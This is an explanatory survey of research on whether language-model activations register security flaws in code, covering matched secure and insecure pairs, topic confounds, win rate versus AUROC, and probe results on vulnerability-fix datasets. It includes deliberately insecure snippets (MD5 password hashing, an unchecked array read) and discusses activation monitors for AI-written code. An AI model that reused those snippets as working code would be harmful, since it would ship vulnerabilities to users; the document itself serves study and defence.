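# Matched secure and insecure completions for studying how language models represent code security

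## The question and the background it needs

Language models write a growing share of the world's software, and some of that code has security flaws. While a model reads or writes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which anyone with access to the model's internals can record. Several research groups have asked whether these activations indicate that a piece of code is vulnerable. If they do, a monitor could flag risky code as it appears, including code the model itself would judge safe, and engineers might be able to alter the activations so that the model writes safer code. Answering the question requires a fair comparison between secure and insecure code, which is surprisingly hard to make.

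Take two short Python functions. One stores a user's password:

```python
def store_password(db, user, password):
    digest = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
    db.save(user, digest)
```

The other opens an encrypted connection to a server:

```python
def open_connection(host):
    context = ssl.create_default_context()
    sock = socket.create_connection((host, 443))
    return context.wrap_socket(sock, server_hostname=host)
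```

The password function is insecure because MD5, which turns a password into a fixed-length fingerprint, runs so fast that a thief with a stolen database can try billions of guesses a second on one graphics card until a fingerprint matches. The network function is secure because the default context makes the client check the server's certificate, a signed statement of identity, and reject impostors.

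Suppose a researcher collects 500 programs like the password function and 500 like the network client, records a model's activations on each, and trains a classifier to tell insecure from secure. It will probably do very well. But every insecure program in the collection deals with passwords and hashing, and every secure one with sockets and host names, so a classifier that had merely learned to recognise cryptography and networking would do just as well. The collection fills only two of the four cells in this table:

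| | Insecure version | Secure version |
|---|---|---|
| Password storage | MD5 (collected) | bcrypt, a deliberately slow hash |
| Network client | Certificate checks switched off | Certificate checks on (collected) |

A topic classifier would be wrong on both empty cells, labeling the bcrypt function as insecure and the client that accepts any impostor as secure. The researcher could not discover these errors from the thousand programs, even by holding some back for testing. Topic is a confound here, a property that varies with security and can be mistaken for it.

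Real collections are less lopsided, but a program's subject still partly predicts whether it is secure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents (models that can edit files and run programs) on tasks built from real vulnerabilities. The agents produced working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, and in 0.7% where it was the exposure of private information. A classifier trained on that code could rank programs by risk better than chance from their subject alone. Subject is also easier to detect than security. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers working from activations distinguished between types of flaw far more reliably than between vulnerable and secure code.

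The remedy is to compare code within a row of the table. The MD5 and bcrypt functions do the same job, so knowing the job doesn't reveal which one is secure. A secure and an insecure piece of code written for the same task form a matched pair, and comparing the model's activations on them cancels much of the shared task's effect.

### Vulnerabilities and their labels

An ordinary bug keeps a program from doing what its user wants, while a vulnerability lets someone do something they should not be able to do, often without breaking anything else. For example, Wu and colleagues describe a document importer that handles normal archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside its own folder.

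One of their test runs shows how easily such a flaw escapes notice. The model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports uploaded archives of YAML files. It wrote 207 lines, tested them with 33 checks of its own, and passed all 14 of the benchmark's hidden functional tests. But it failed all four hidden security tests because it used the YAML library's default loader, which lets an uploader use tags in a file to choose what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, given the same task, used the library's restricted loader and passed all the tests.

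Security specialists sort flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard numbered list of types of software flaw. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. CWE-295 is improper certificate validation, as in a network client with its certificate checks switched off. Wiryadi (2026) explains in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* that a CVE is a single disclosed vulnerability, which carries one or more CWE labels.

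To decide which programs count as insecure, researchers either run an attack against each program or give its source to a static analyser, a tool that inspects code for known dangerous patterns without running it. Both methods can miss flaws. A successful attack proves that the flaw exists, as Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, but no set of attacks covers every malicious input. "Secure" in this literature therefore means that the chosen method found no flaw. A program that does nothing passes every security test, so careful studies also check that the code works.

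In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, current agents wrote code that passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but even the strongest agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. The tasks are harder than everyday programming because the builders favoured large projects and complicated fixes. The instructions never mention security, and adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6-Sol's share of working and secure solutions from 24.7% to 46.2%. So on many tasks the model could write secure code but didn't until asked, which makes its internal state as it writes insecure code worth examining.

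### Tokens, activations and probes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software around the model draws one token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The text generated this way in response to a prompt is called the completion.

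A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A model that has written `requests.get(url, verify=` might, at temperature 1, give `True` a probability of 80% and `False`, which turns off certificate checks, 20%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of `False` falls to about 6%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so `False` never appears. A set of ten completions sampled at temperature 1 would include both versions about 90% of the time, and only chance would determine which completions got which version.

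Experimenters choose the sampling temperature to suit their purpose. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, sample at 1.0, which makes a single prompt more likely to yield both secure and insecure code. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, mainly use 0 so that they can attribute a change in the code to a change in the prompt.

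The model processes text through a series of layers before it outputs scores. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to every token's vector, using that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. The vectors at each layer and token are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model often used in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a function of 100 tokens produces about 13 million numbers. Researchers reduce this by choosing one layer and either keeping only the last token's vector, as *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) does, or averaging the vectors of all the tokens in the completion, as Yan and Yao do.

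In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. They don't depend on who wrote the text, so a model that reads back its own completion after the same prompt computes the same activations, apart from rounding, as it did while writing. Researchers can therefore generate code first, label it, and record the activations afterwards.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies the code as insecure when $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b$ is above zero. Training finds the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ that best fit a set of labelled examples. Melo and colleagues defend using a simple classifier by arguing that a more complex one could combine weak, scattered signals into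 an answer, and that its success would then be evidence about the classifier more than about the model.

Even a linear probe, if it has 4,096 weights, can almost always fit a few hundred training examples, including ones with random labels, so it has to be judged on examples kept out of training. A good score on those examples shows that the information is present in a form the probe can read. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information to pick the next token. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the code changes.

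### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement that a model "represents" code security can mean at least three things, and papers sometimes slide from one to another.

The most modest claim is that a model's activations differ between secure and insecure code that it is given to read. Testing this takes labelled code of both kinds for the same tasks, and a probe that still works on projects outside its training data. Human repairs to vulnerable software are the natural source of such code, because each repair provides an insecure version and a secure one. Wiryadi trains on these pairs and puts each software project entirely in either the training data or the test data, so that the probe cannot do better by recognizing a project. A positive result would be enough for building an automatic code reviewer.

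A claim about writing goes further: that activations register a flaw in code the model has just produced. Activations depend only on the text, but a model's own code follows a prompt and is in the model's own style, so a probe trained on human repairs may not work on it. If a model also tends to avoid the flaws that its activations register, the flaws left in its code will disproportionately be ones they do not register. Success at detecting flaws in other people's code would then overstate success on the model's own. The right evidence is a set of completions by the model under study, labelled after they are generated, with secure and insecure ones answering the same prompt.

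In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) write that models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities while generating them. They measure something narrower than awareness: how closely the activations on generated tokens align with a direction in activation space derived from code supplied to the model.

A model's answers to questions about code are another kind of evidence. Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code that the agents had written, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. But during a review the model rereads the code with a question about bugs in the prompt, so its activations may hold information that was absent when it wrote the code. A model's answers can also fail to reflect information that its activations do hold. Wiryadi reports that models asked for a written verdict mostly gave the same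 one for a vulnerable function and its fix, even where a probe could rank the two.

The boldest claim is that a model's activations indicate, before it has written any code, that a flaw is likely. To test this, a probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt. Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, those activations are identical for every completion of the same prompt. If four of ten completions are insecure, the probe cannot identify which four and can at best estimate the rate. A test of forecasting therefore needs different prompts with different outcomes. The prompts must also be similar enough that the probe cannot succeed just by detecting the type of task, for example because password tasks go wrong more often than networking tasks. Sternfeld and colleagues come close to this by changing as little as a single character of a prompt and training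 separate probes for each type of flaw and programming language.

### Two versions from one task

Human repairs can test the claim about reading, but testing the claims about writing and forecasting requires code that the model produces itself. Experimenters can get secure and insecure versions from one task in three ways. They can sample the same prompt many times and keep one secure and one insecure completion, called a sampled pair. They can make very small changes to the prompt, such as a typo, until the code switches from one version to the other. Or they can supply the opening of the answer, called a prefill, using a secure one in one run and an insecure one in another, and let the model continue from it.

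## How matched pairs cancel the topic, and how results are scored

All three methods produce matched pairs, with an activation vector for each version. The case for comparing the two vectors rests on some short arithmetic. Suppose that a model's activations on a piece of code are the sum of a part due to the task, a part due to the flaw, and a remainder. For task $i$, with 1 marking the insecure version and 0 the secure one,

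$$\mathbf{a}_{i,1} = \mathbf{t}_i + \boldsymbol{\delta} + \mathbf{e}_{i,1}, \qquad \mathbf{a}_{i,0} = \mathbf{t}_i + \mathbf{e}_{i,0}.$$

The task effect $\mathbf{t}_i$ covers everything the two versions share. For the MD5 and bcrypt functions, that includes passwords, hashing, Python and the call that saves the result. The security effect $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the shift that accompanies insecure code in any task. The residual noise $\mathbf{e}$ is anything else specific to one version, such as a variable name or an extra comment.

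Subtracting the secure vector from the insecure one gives

$$\mathbf{a}_{i,1} - \mathbf{a}_{i,0} = \boldsymbol{\delta} + (\mathbf{e}_{i,1} - \mathbf{e}_{i,0}).$$

Subtracting within a pair cancels the task effect, however large it is, so the researcher doesn't have to measure it or even know what the topics were. Averaging the differences over many pairs then reduces the noise and leaves an estimate of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, but only if the noise is unrelated to security. If secure versions tend to be longer, for example, averaging doesn't remove the effect of length, and the estimate includes it.

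The estimate is the mean-difference direction, which is the average activation for insecure code minus the average for secure code. (Some studies subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign.) To score new code, a researcher uses the components of this direction as the weights of a linear probe. A higher weighted sum of the code's activations means a higher risk score.

### Why two scores can disagree

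Suppose a direction gives these risk scores to three matched pairs:

| Task | Insecure version | Secure version |
|---|---|---|
| Password storage | 12 | 11 |
| Archive import | 8 | 7 |
| Network client | 5 | 3 |

The paired win rate is the share of pairs in which the insecure version gets the higher score. Here it is 100%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores above a randomly chosen secure one, regardless of their tasks. The insecure example scores higher in only six of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67. For instance, the insecure network client scores below the secure password function, because all the password code scores high.

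The same thing happens in general, and a simple model shows by how much. Along the chosen direction, let $m$ be the security gap, $s^2$ the variance of the noise and $t^2$ the variance of the task effects, and let noise and task effects both follow bell curves. Within a pair, the insecure score minus the secure score averages $m$ and has variance $2s^2$, since each version brings its own noise. Between two different tasks the average is still $m$, but each version also brings its own task effect, which adds $2t^2$ to the variance. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, then

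$$\text{win rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2s^2}}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2(s^2+t^2)}}\right).$$

(The AUROC formula neglects comparisons within a task, which make up one in a thousand when there are 1,000 pairs.)

Take a win rate of 87.5% and an AUROC of 0.648, about what Melo and colleagues report for human-written C code. Since $\Phi(1.15)$ is 87.5% and $\Phi(0.38)$ is 64.8%, the two fractions in the formulas are 1.15 and 0.38. Dividing one by the other and squaring gives

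$$\frac{s^2+t^2}{s^2} = \left(\frac{1.15}{0.38}\right)^2 \approx 9.2,$$

so the task variance is about eight times the noise variance. In units where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the flaw moves the score by about 1.6, while the gap between two randomly chosen tasks has a standard deviation of about 4. The flaw's effect is easy to see within a pair and mostly lost between tasks.

The factor of eight comes from a simplified model, not a measurement. The win rate came from the raw mean-difference direction, and the AUROC came from a separately trained probe that used only the 50 main directions of variation in the activations. The model also assumes that a flaw shifts the score by the same amount in every task, so it counts any variation in the shift as noise. Still, a constant security effect and large differences between tasks are enough to produce a gap this large between the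 two scores.

The win rate is the better test of whether activations carry any information about security, because topic can't affect it. But it overstates how useful that information would be to a monitor that sees one program at a time. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) point out in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* that ranking a function against its own repair is easier than giving a verdict on it, since ranking needs no threshold. Medical statisticians make the same complaint about comparing a patient only with a matched healthy person. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) note in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* that doctors never have to decide which of two people is sick.

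### When some tasks go wrong more often than others

So far, every task has had one secure and one insecure version, so differences between tasks could only lower AUROC. Samples from a model are rarely this balanced. If one prompt yields insecure code 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, differences between tasks can raise AUROC.

Janes and colleagues show both effects with simulated data on a medical test used at two centres, where healthy patients at one centre get higher readings. The test's accuracy within each centre is the same. When half the patients at each centre have the disease, pooling the centres makes the test look worse than it is. When 83% of patients have the disease at the centre with higher readings and 36% have it at the other, pooling makes the test look better than it is.

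This inflation can be large. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied whether a coding agent's failures can be predicted. They describe two tasks that one agent tried ten times each, failing once on the first and nine times on the second. A predictor that uses no information about the individual attempt, and scores it by its task's failure rate, reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same score. On a set of 80,036 attempts, a predictor of this kind reached 0.945 overall and 0.50 within tasks.

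The reason is that AUROC pools two kinds of comparison. If a fraction $w$ of all comparisons are between attempts at the same task, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

and $w$ is usually tiny. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, it was under 0.07%. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives a case from answers to reasoning questions, where one measure of a model's confidence scored 0.583 within questions, 0.801 between them and 0.799 pooled. The pooled figure hardly registers the weak result within questions. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, adds a useful guarantee: any score that depends only on the question gets exactly 0.5 within it, since every comparison is a tie.

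Activation probes are prone to this problem because activations hold so much information about the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on two models' activations during the first ten turns of an attempt. The probes identified the software project with an AUROC as high as 1.00, but they were close to chance at predicting which attempts at a given task would fail, with an average within-task AUROC of 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other.

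For sampled completions, then, the reliable score compares secure and insecure code from the same prompt. When each prompt has one secure and one insecure completion, this score is the paired win rate. When prompts have more completions, a researcher can compute an AUROC within each prompt and average the results, either weighting all prompts equally or giving more weight to those with more pairs.

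### What the pairing changes

It's tempting to think that the mean-difference direction avoids topic because the researcher subtracts within pairs. In fact, with $N$ balanced pairs,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(\mathbf{a}_{i,1}-\mathbf{a}_{i,0}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{a}_{i,1} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{a}_{i,0}.$$

The average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the secure and insecure averages, so a researcher who lost the record of which secure function belonged with which insecure one would still compute the same direction. The topic cancels because the dataset includes every topic equally often on both sides.

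Topics don't cancel when a prompt makes up different shares of the secure and insecure averages. Suppose a password prompt gives eight insecure completions and two secure ones, and a networking prompt gives two insecure and eight secure. Password code then makes up 80% of the insecure average and 20% of the secure one, and the mean-difference direction becomes $\boldsymbol{\delta} + 0.6(\mathbf{t}_{\text{password}} - \mathbf{t}_{\text{network}})$, plus noise. The direction now includes 60% of the difference between the topics. Keeping one secure and one insecure completion per prompt removes it.

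Matching also makes the estimate more precise. Along the direction, the security gap estimated from $N$ matched pairs has variance $2s^2/N$. If the secure and insecure programs came from unrelated tasks, the variance would be $2(s^2+t^2)/N$, even if no topic were more common on one side than the other. With the figures from the worked example, a researcher would need about nine times as many unrelated programs for the same precision. The analysis has to take the pairing into account, or the reported uncertainty will include the differences between tasks.

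The record matters most when a researcher trains a probe. A trained probe gives more weight to activations that differ more between secure and insecure code, and less weight to those that vary a lot among examples with the same label. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical way of fitting a linear classifier, does this explicitly by multiplying the mean-difference direction by the inverse of the covariance within each class. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies this correction when measuring its probes' accuracy. Variation between tasks lowers an activation's weight if the method ignores the pairs, but using the pairs removes that variation, so only noise lowers the weight.

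Imagine a model with just two activations, each with a noise variance of 1. A flaw raises the first by 2 and the second by 1, but the first also varies between tasks, with a variance of 9. Discriminant analysis gives these results:

| Fitting method | Weights | Win rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the pairs | 0.2 and 1 | 83% | 0.80 |
| Uses the pairs | 2 and 1 | 94% | 0.71 |

The method that ignores the pairs gives almost no weight to the first activation, although that activation better separates secure from insecure code within a task. This weighting is right for a monitor that reads isolated programs, but it excludes the best evidence of what the model represents about a flaw.

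### Fitting a probe to pairs

A simple way to use the pairs is to centre the activations by averaging the vectors of all completions for each prompt and subtracting that average from each vector. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, in follow-up experiments on whether activations distinguish code that passes its tests from code that fails them. They then compute a mean-difference direction from the centred vectors. Centring removes the task effect even when a prompt has eight completions of one kind and two of the other.

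A second approach trains the probe on the differences $\mathbf{a}_{i,1}-\mathbf{a}_{i,0}$. This probe must have no offset $b$. If every difference runs from secure to insecure, all the training examples have the same label, and a probe with an offset could fit them by raising the offset, without learning anything about the code.

Epidemiologists met the same problem when they compared patients with healthy people of the same age or neighbourhood, and their solution was conditional logistic regression. It starts from an ordinary logistic model but gives each matched set its own baseline risk $\alpha_i$, so that the log-odds of being insecure are $\alpha_i + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}$. Estimating a separate baseline for every prompt from two completions would be hopeless. As *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* explains,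 the method avoids this by taking as given that exactly one member of the set is a case, and asking only which one. For a matched pair, the probability that it is the first member is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha_i+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}_{i,1}}}{e^{\alpha_i+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}_{i,1}}+e^{\alpha_i+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}_{i,0}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{a}_{i,1}-\mathbf{a}_{i,0})}}.$$

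The baseline cancels, leaving a logistic regression on the difference, without an offset. So for one-to-one pairs, the second approach is the same as conditional logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression on centred pairs gives the same direction, with weights twice as large, unless the researcher adds a penalty on large weights. In practice a penalty is necessary, because a probe usually has far more weights than there are pairs to fit.

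The methods differ when a prompt has many completions. Conditional logistic regression then compares the set of completions that are insecure with every other set of the same size. If two of ten completions are insecure, there are 45 possible sets. Prompts whose completions are all secure or all insecure do not affect the estimate, since only one set is possible. In medical studies, ignoring the matching usually biases the estimated effect towards zero, according to the reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*. In the two-activation example, the first activation's weight likewise moved towards zero, from 2 to 0.2.

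Centring can make AUROC misleading. It doesn't change the win rate, because it subtracts the same amount from both scores in a pair. But in the worked example, it would raise AUROC from 0.648 to about 0.95, higher even than the win rate, because each centred score already includes a comparison with the other completion in its pair. A monitor that sees only one completion can't make that comparison, so the centred AUROC doesn't show how well it would perform.

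### Splitting and counting the data

To test a probe on code it hasn't seen, researchers usually divide the data into parts called folds and test on each fold in turn after training on the others. With matched data, all completions of a prompt belong in the same fold. Otherwise the probe can memorise the prompt, which can lower or raise its score. If the MD5 function is in the training data and its bcrypt twin is in the test data, a probe that has learned to label code for that prompt insecure will get the twin wrong, and the score falls. Melo and colleagues attribute an increase in AUROC of 0.055 for last-token activations and 0.016 for averaged ones to keeping pairs together. If nine of a prompt's ten completions are insecure, memorising the prompt usually gives the right answer, and the score rises.

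Even when all completions of a prompt are kept in one fold, a predictor can score above chance by recognising the type of task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues grouped their folds this way, and a predictor that saw only the task description and the project's name still got pooled AUROCs of about 0.60. Its within-task AUROC was 0.50, which is chance. A study of sampled code therefore needs grouped folds to keep test prompts out of the training data, and a within-prompt score to remove differences between tasks.

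Related prompts can also share a flaw. If fifty password prompts all contrast MD5 with bcrypt, a probe that detects the word "md5" will correctly classify password prompts it has never seen. To test whether a probe has learned anything broader, researchers hold out whole CWEs. Wiryadi trained on four CWEs, including SQL injection, then tested on disclosed vulnerabilities not labeled with any of them.

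The last choice is what to count as one observation. Completions of the same prompt resemble each other, so a hundred pairs from one prompt are much weaker evidence than one pair from each of a hundred prompts. Suppose the win rate is 60% over 150 prompts with 20 pairs each. Treating all 3,000 pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 62%. With one pair per prompt, it would be about 52% to 68%. The correct interval lies between these two, depending on how similar the pairs within a prompt are. Wiryadi avoids the problem by averaging the results across all the functions a repair touched, so that each vulnerability counts once.

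A common way to get the correct interval is to draw whole prompts at random with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat many times. A prompt drawn twice has to count twice. Miglani and colleagues disclose that their code merged these repeats, so they don't claim statistical significance from those intervals. They also chose the best layer using the same scores they reported, which favours layers that scored well by chance. Choosing the layer inside the training folds would avoid that.

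Even correct intervals tend to be wide. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used activations from before a model states its answer to compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question. It ranked the correct answer higher in 68% of 209 pairs, with an interval from 60% to 76%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that 142 tasks with both successes and failures were enough to reliably detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554, but that they could easily miss one of 0.53.

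## Evidence from human-written vulnerable code and its fixes

When programmers repair a vulnerability in an open-source project, the project's history keeps the function as it stood before and after. Here is an invented example in C, which reads one byte of a network packet:

```c
int read_byte(struct packet *p, int i) {
    return p->data[i];
}
```

The repaired version checks the position first:

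```c
int read_byte(struct packet *p, int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= p->length)
        return -1;
    return p->data[i];
}
```

Without the check, the function returns whatever is in memory at position `i`, even past the end of the packet, which is an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125). Public repositories contain thousands of matched pairs like this one, so researchers can compare a model's activations on insecure and secure code without generating code themselves.

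### Where the pairs come from

He and Vechev (2023) assembled SVEN, the dataset that much of this research uses, in *Large Language Models for Code*. They inspected candidate fixes by hand because existing collections contained many changes unrelated to security. One collection listed a commit (a recorded change to a project) as the fix for a path traversal flaw because its message contained the words "path" and "fix", but the commit only changed a directory name. SVEN has 803 pairs of functions, 380 in Python and 423 in C or C++, and covers nine CWEs.

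The mix of flaws differs by language. All 204 SQL injection pairs are in Python, where they make up more than half the data, and their functions average 18 lines. All 145 out-of-bounds read pairs are in C or C++, and their functions average 188 lines. A difference between results on Python and on C could therefore come from the language, the type of flaw or the length of the function.

SVEN's labels are good by the standards of the field. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) gives their accuracy as 94%. For *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) checked 100 functions that another dataset labelled vulnerable. They found a vulnerability in 68, none in 23, and could not decide about the other 9. If a function was never vulnerable, its "fix" is no safer, and a perfect detector of security would order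 the two correctly only half the time. With labels like those, its win rate would be at most 84% to 89%, and a probe that did better would have to be using something other than security.

PrimeVul is much larger, with more than 220,000 C and C++ functions, about 6,000 of them vulnerable. Most of its functions have no partner. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier trained on surface features did almost as well on such data as language models fine-tuned for the task. The classifier used 23 simple measurements of each function, such as the number of loops, local variables and type casts. Its F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, was 20.3, compared with 20.7 for the best of the five language models.

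PrimeVul also has a subset that pairs vulnerable functions with their fixes, so surface features that both versions share can't help a model tell them apart. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 could not distinguish most of these vulnerable functions from their fixes. Newer models have the same trouble when they see one function at a time. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on six sets of pairs. The models flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the fix in 6% to 25% of pairs, while random guessing would achieve 25%. They fell short of chance because they tended to give both versions the same answer.

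### Ordering a pair and judging a single function

Activations do better than these answers, but how much better depends on the test. Melo and colleagues studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, using three sets of repairs to C code: DeltaSecommits (1,618 pairs), the C pairs from SVEN, and PreciseBugs (4,101 pairs).

They first tested whether linear probes could tell one type of flaw from another using the model's activations. For each pair of CWEs in DeltaSecommits, such as buffer overflows and SQL injections, they trained a probe on vulnerable functions only. The median AUROC was 0.877, although closely related memory errors were harder to separate, at 0.58 to 0.72. They then trained the same kind of probe to separate vulnerable functions from fixed ones, and its AUROC peaked at 0.648. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe.

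Some of the gap between 0.877 and 0.648 is probably due to topic. Functions with different CWEs come from different programs, so a probe for flaw types can score higher by recognising the code's topic, while a probe for vulnerable versus fixed code can't.

Melo and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction from training pairs and used it to score both versions in each held-out pair. The vulnerable version scored higher than the fixed one in 87% to 88% of these pairs. Models with 13 to 15 billion parameters did no better than those with 7 billion. Large differences between functions can explain why the AUROC is so much lower than this within-pair accuracy.

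*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) found the same pattern in newer and larger models, including Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. Its more elaborate probe reads four layers and learns which tokens to weight most, and the prompt includes a description of the surrounding project. On PrimeVul's 435 test pairs, the probe labelled 59% to 60% of individual functions correctly, where chance is 50%. It labelled both versions correctly in 20% to 22% of pairs and both incorrectly in only 2% to 3%. In the remaining pairs, roughly three quarters of the total, it gave both versions the same label. When it gave the two versions different labels, it was right about nine times in ten.

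Single functions may be so hard for the probe because a flaw often sits in a line or two, and averaging over a long function dilutes it. Consistent with this, replacing the learned weights with a plain average over tokens lowered validation accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. Removing everything from the prompt except the function made no significant difference. The probe also did not depend much on recognising projects, since accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 points when no project appeared in both the training and the evaluation data.

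### Flaws the probe has not seen

A probe could order pairs well by learning a few specific repairs, such as the bounds check in the packet example. To test for this, Melo and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of four families of flaw and applied it to the others. On average, a direction from one family ordered 83.9% of another family's pairs correctly. Transfer involving injection flaws was weaker, at 70% to 75%. The direction must therefore reflect something the families share, which could be security or some other feature of repairs. The weaker transfer involving injection fits either explanation. Programmers often repair a memory error by adding a check but can repair an SQL injection by rewriting the query, so a direction that responded to added checks would transfer poorly between them.

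Wiryadi made a harder test by changing the dataset as well as the type of flaw. He trained one probe for each of five models on SVEN's Python pairs, which cover SQL injection, command injection, path traversal and cross-site scripting. He then applied the probes, without retraining, to disclosed vulnerabilities from another collection, PatchEval. Of these, 234 had none of the four training types among their labels, and 147 of the 234 needed a change to only one function. The win rates were:

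| Model | Training types (169 cases) | New types (234 cases) | New types, one function (147 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 75.9% | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79.8% | 69.4% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.5% | 61.6% | 60.8% |
| Devstral-Small | 67.1% | 64.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 66.3% | 66.7% | 63.4% |

Every figure is significantly above 50%, so some of what the probes learned from four kinds of Python flaw applies to other kinds. The effect is modest, however, and with 147 cases, each win rate has a margin of error of about eight points, so the true value of the lowest could be 53%. The probes for the two Qwen models did about ten points worse on new types of flaw, which suggests that they had also learned patterns specific to the training types.

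Wiryadi also asked each model whether a function was vulnerable. Depending on the model and the prompt, the written verdict was the same for both versions in 72% to 97% of the 147 cases, and right about both in only 1% to 13%. The probe did much better, but a one-word verdict can hide a difference in the model's estimates. A model that considers one version 70% likely to be vulnerable and the other 60% likely will usually answer "yes" to both. When Wiryadi compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead, ties almost disappeared. If the model also reasoned step by step before answering, these probabilities ordered 45% to 58% of pairs correctly. The probe still did better for every model, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five. There is therefore strong evidence that the activations hold more information about vulnerability than the written verdicts,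 but only weak evidence that they hold more than the probabilities after reasoning.

In preliminary runs, Wiryadi's probes performed at chance on the SVEN flaws found mainly in C and C++, whereas Melo and colleagues report a win rate of 86% to 87% on SVEN's C pairs. The results may still be consistent if Wiryadi's runs measured something closer to AUROC, which was only 0.648 for Melo and colleagues with nearly four times as many pairs. Wiryadi leaves open whether the chance performance is due to the language, the number of examples or the type of flaw.

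Yu, Mangal and colleagues, in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, found a similar divide between types of flaw. They trained a separate probe for each of SVEN's nine CWEs in three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Their accuracies on balanced test sets were:

| Model size | Asking the model | Probe, code alone | Probe, with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51% | 66% | 69% |
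| 7 billion | 49% | 68% | 79% |
| 14 billion | 40% | 75% | 82% |

In the last column, the prompt included labelled examples of vulnerable and secure code before the function in question. Because those examples prime the model for vulnerabilities, the middle column is a better guide to what activations encode when the prompt doesn't mention them.

The gap between probing and asking is smaller than the last row suggests. The 14-billion-parameter model gave no usable answer 27% of the time, and those cases count as errors, which put its accuracy below chance. The test sets were also small, probably about ten functions per CWE and 90 in total, since the accuracies for individual CWEs are all multiples of 10%. With 90 functions, a score of 82% has a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 90%, so the apparent gain from 7 to 14 billion parameters could be due to chance.

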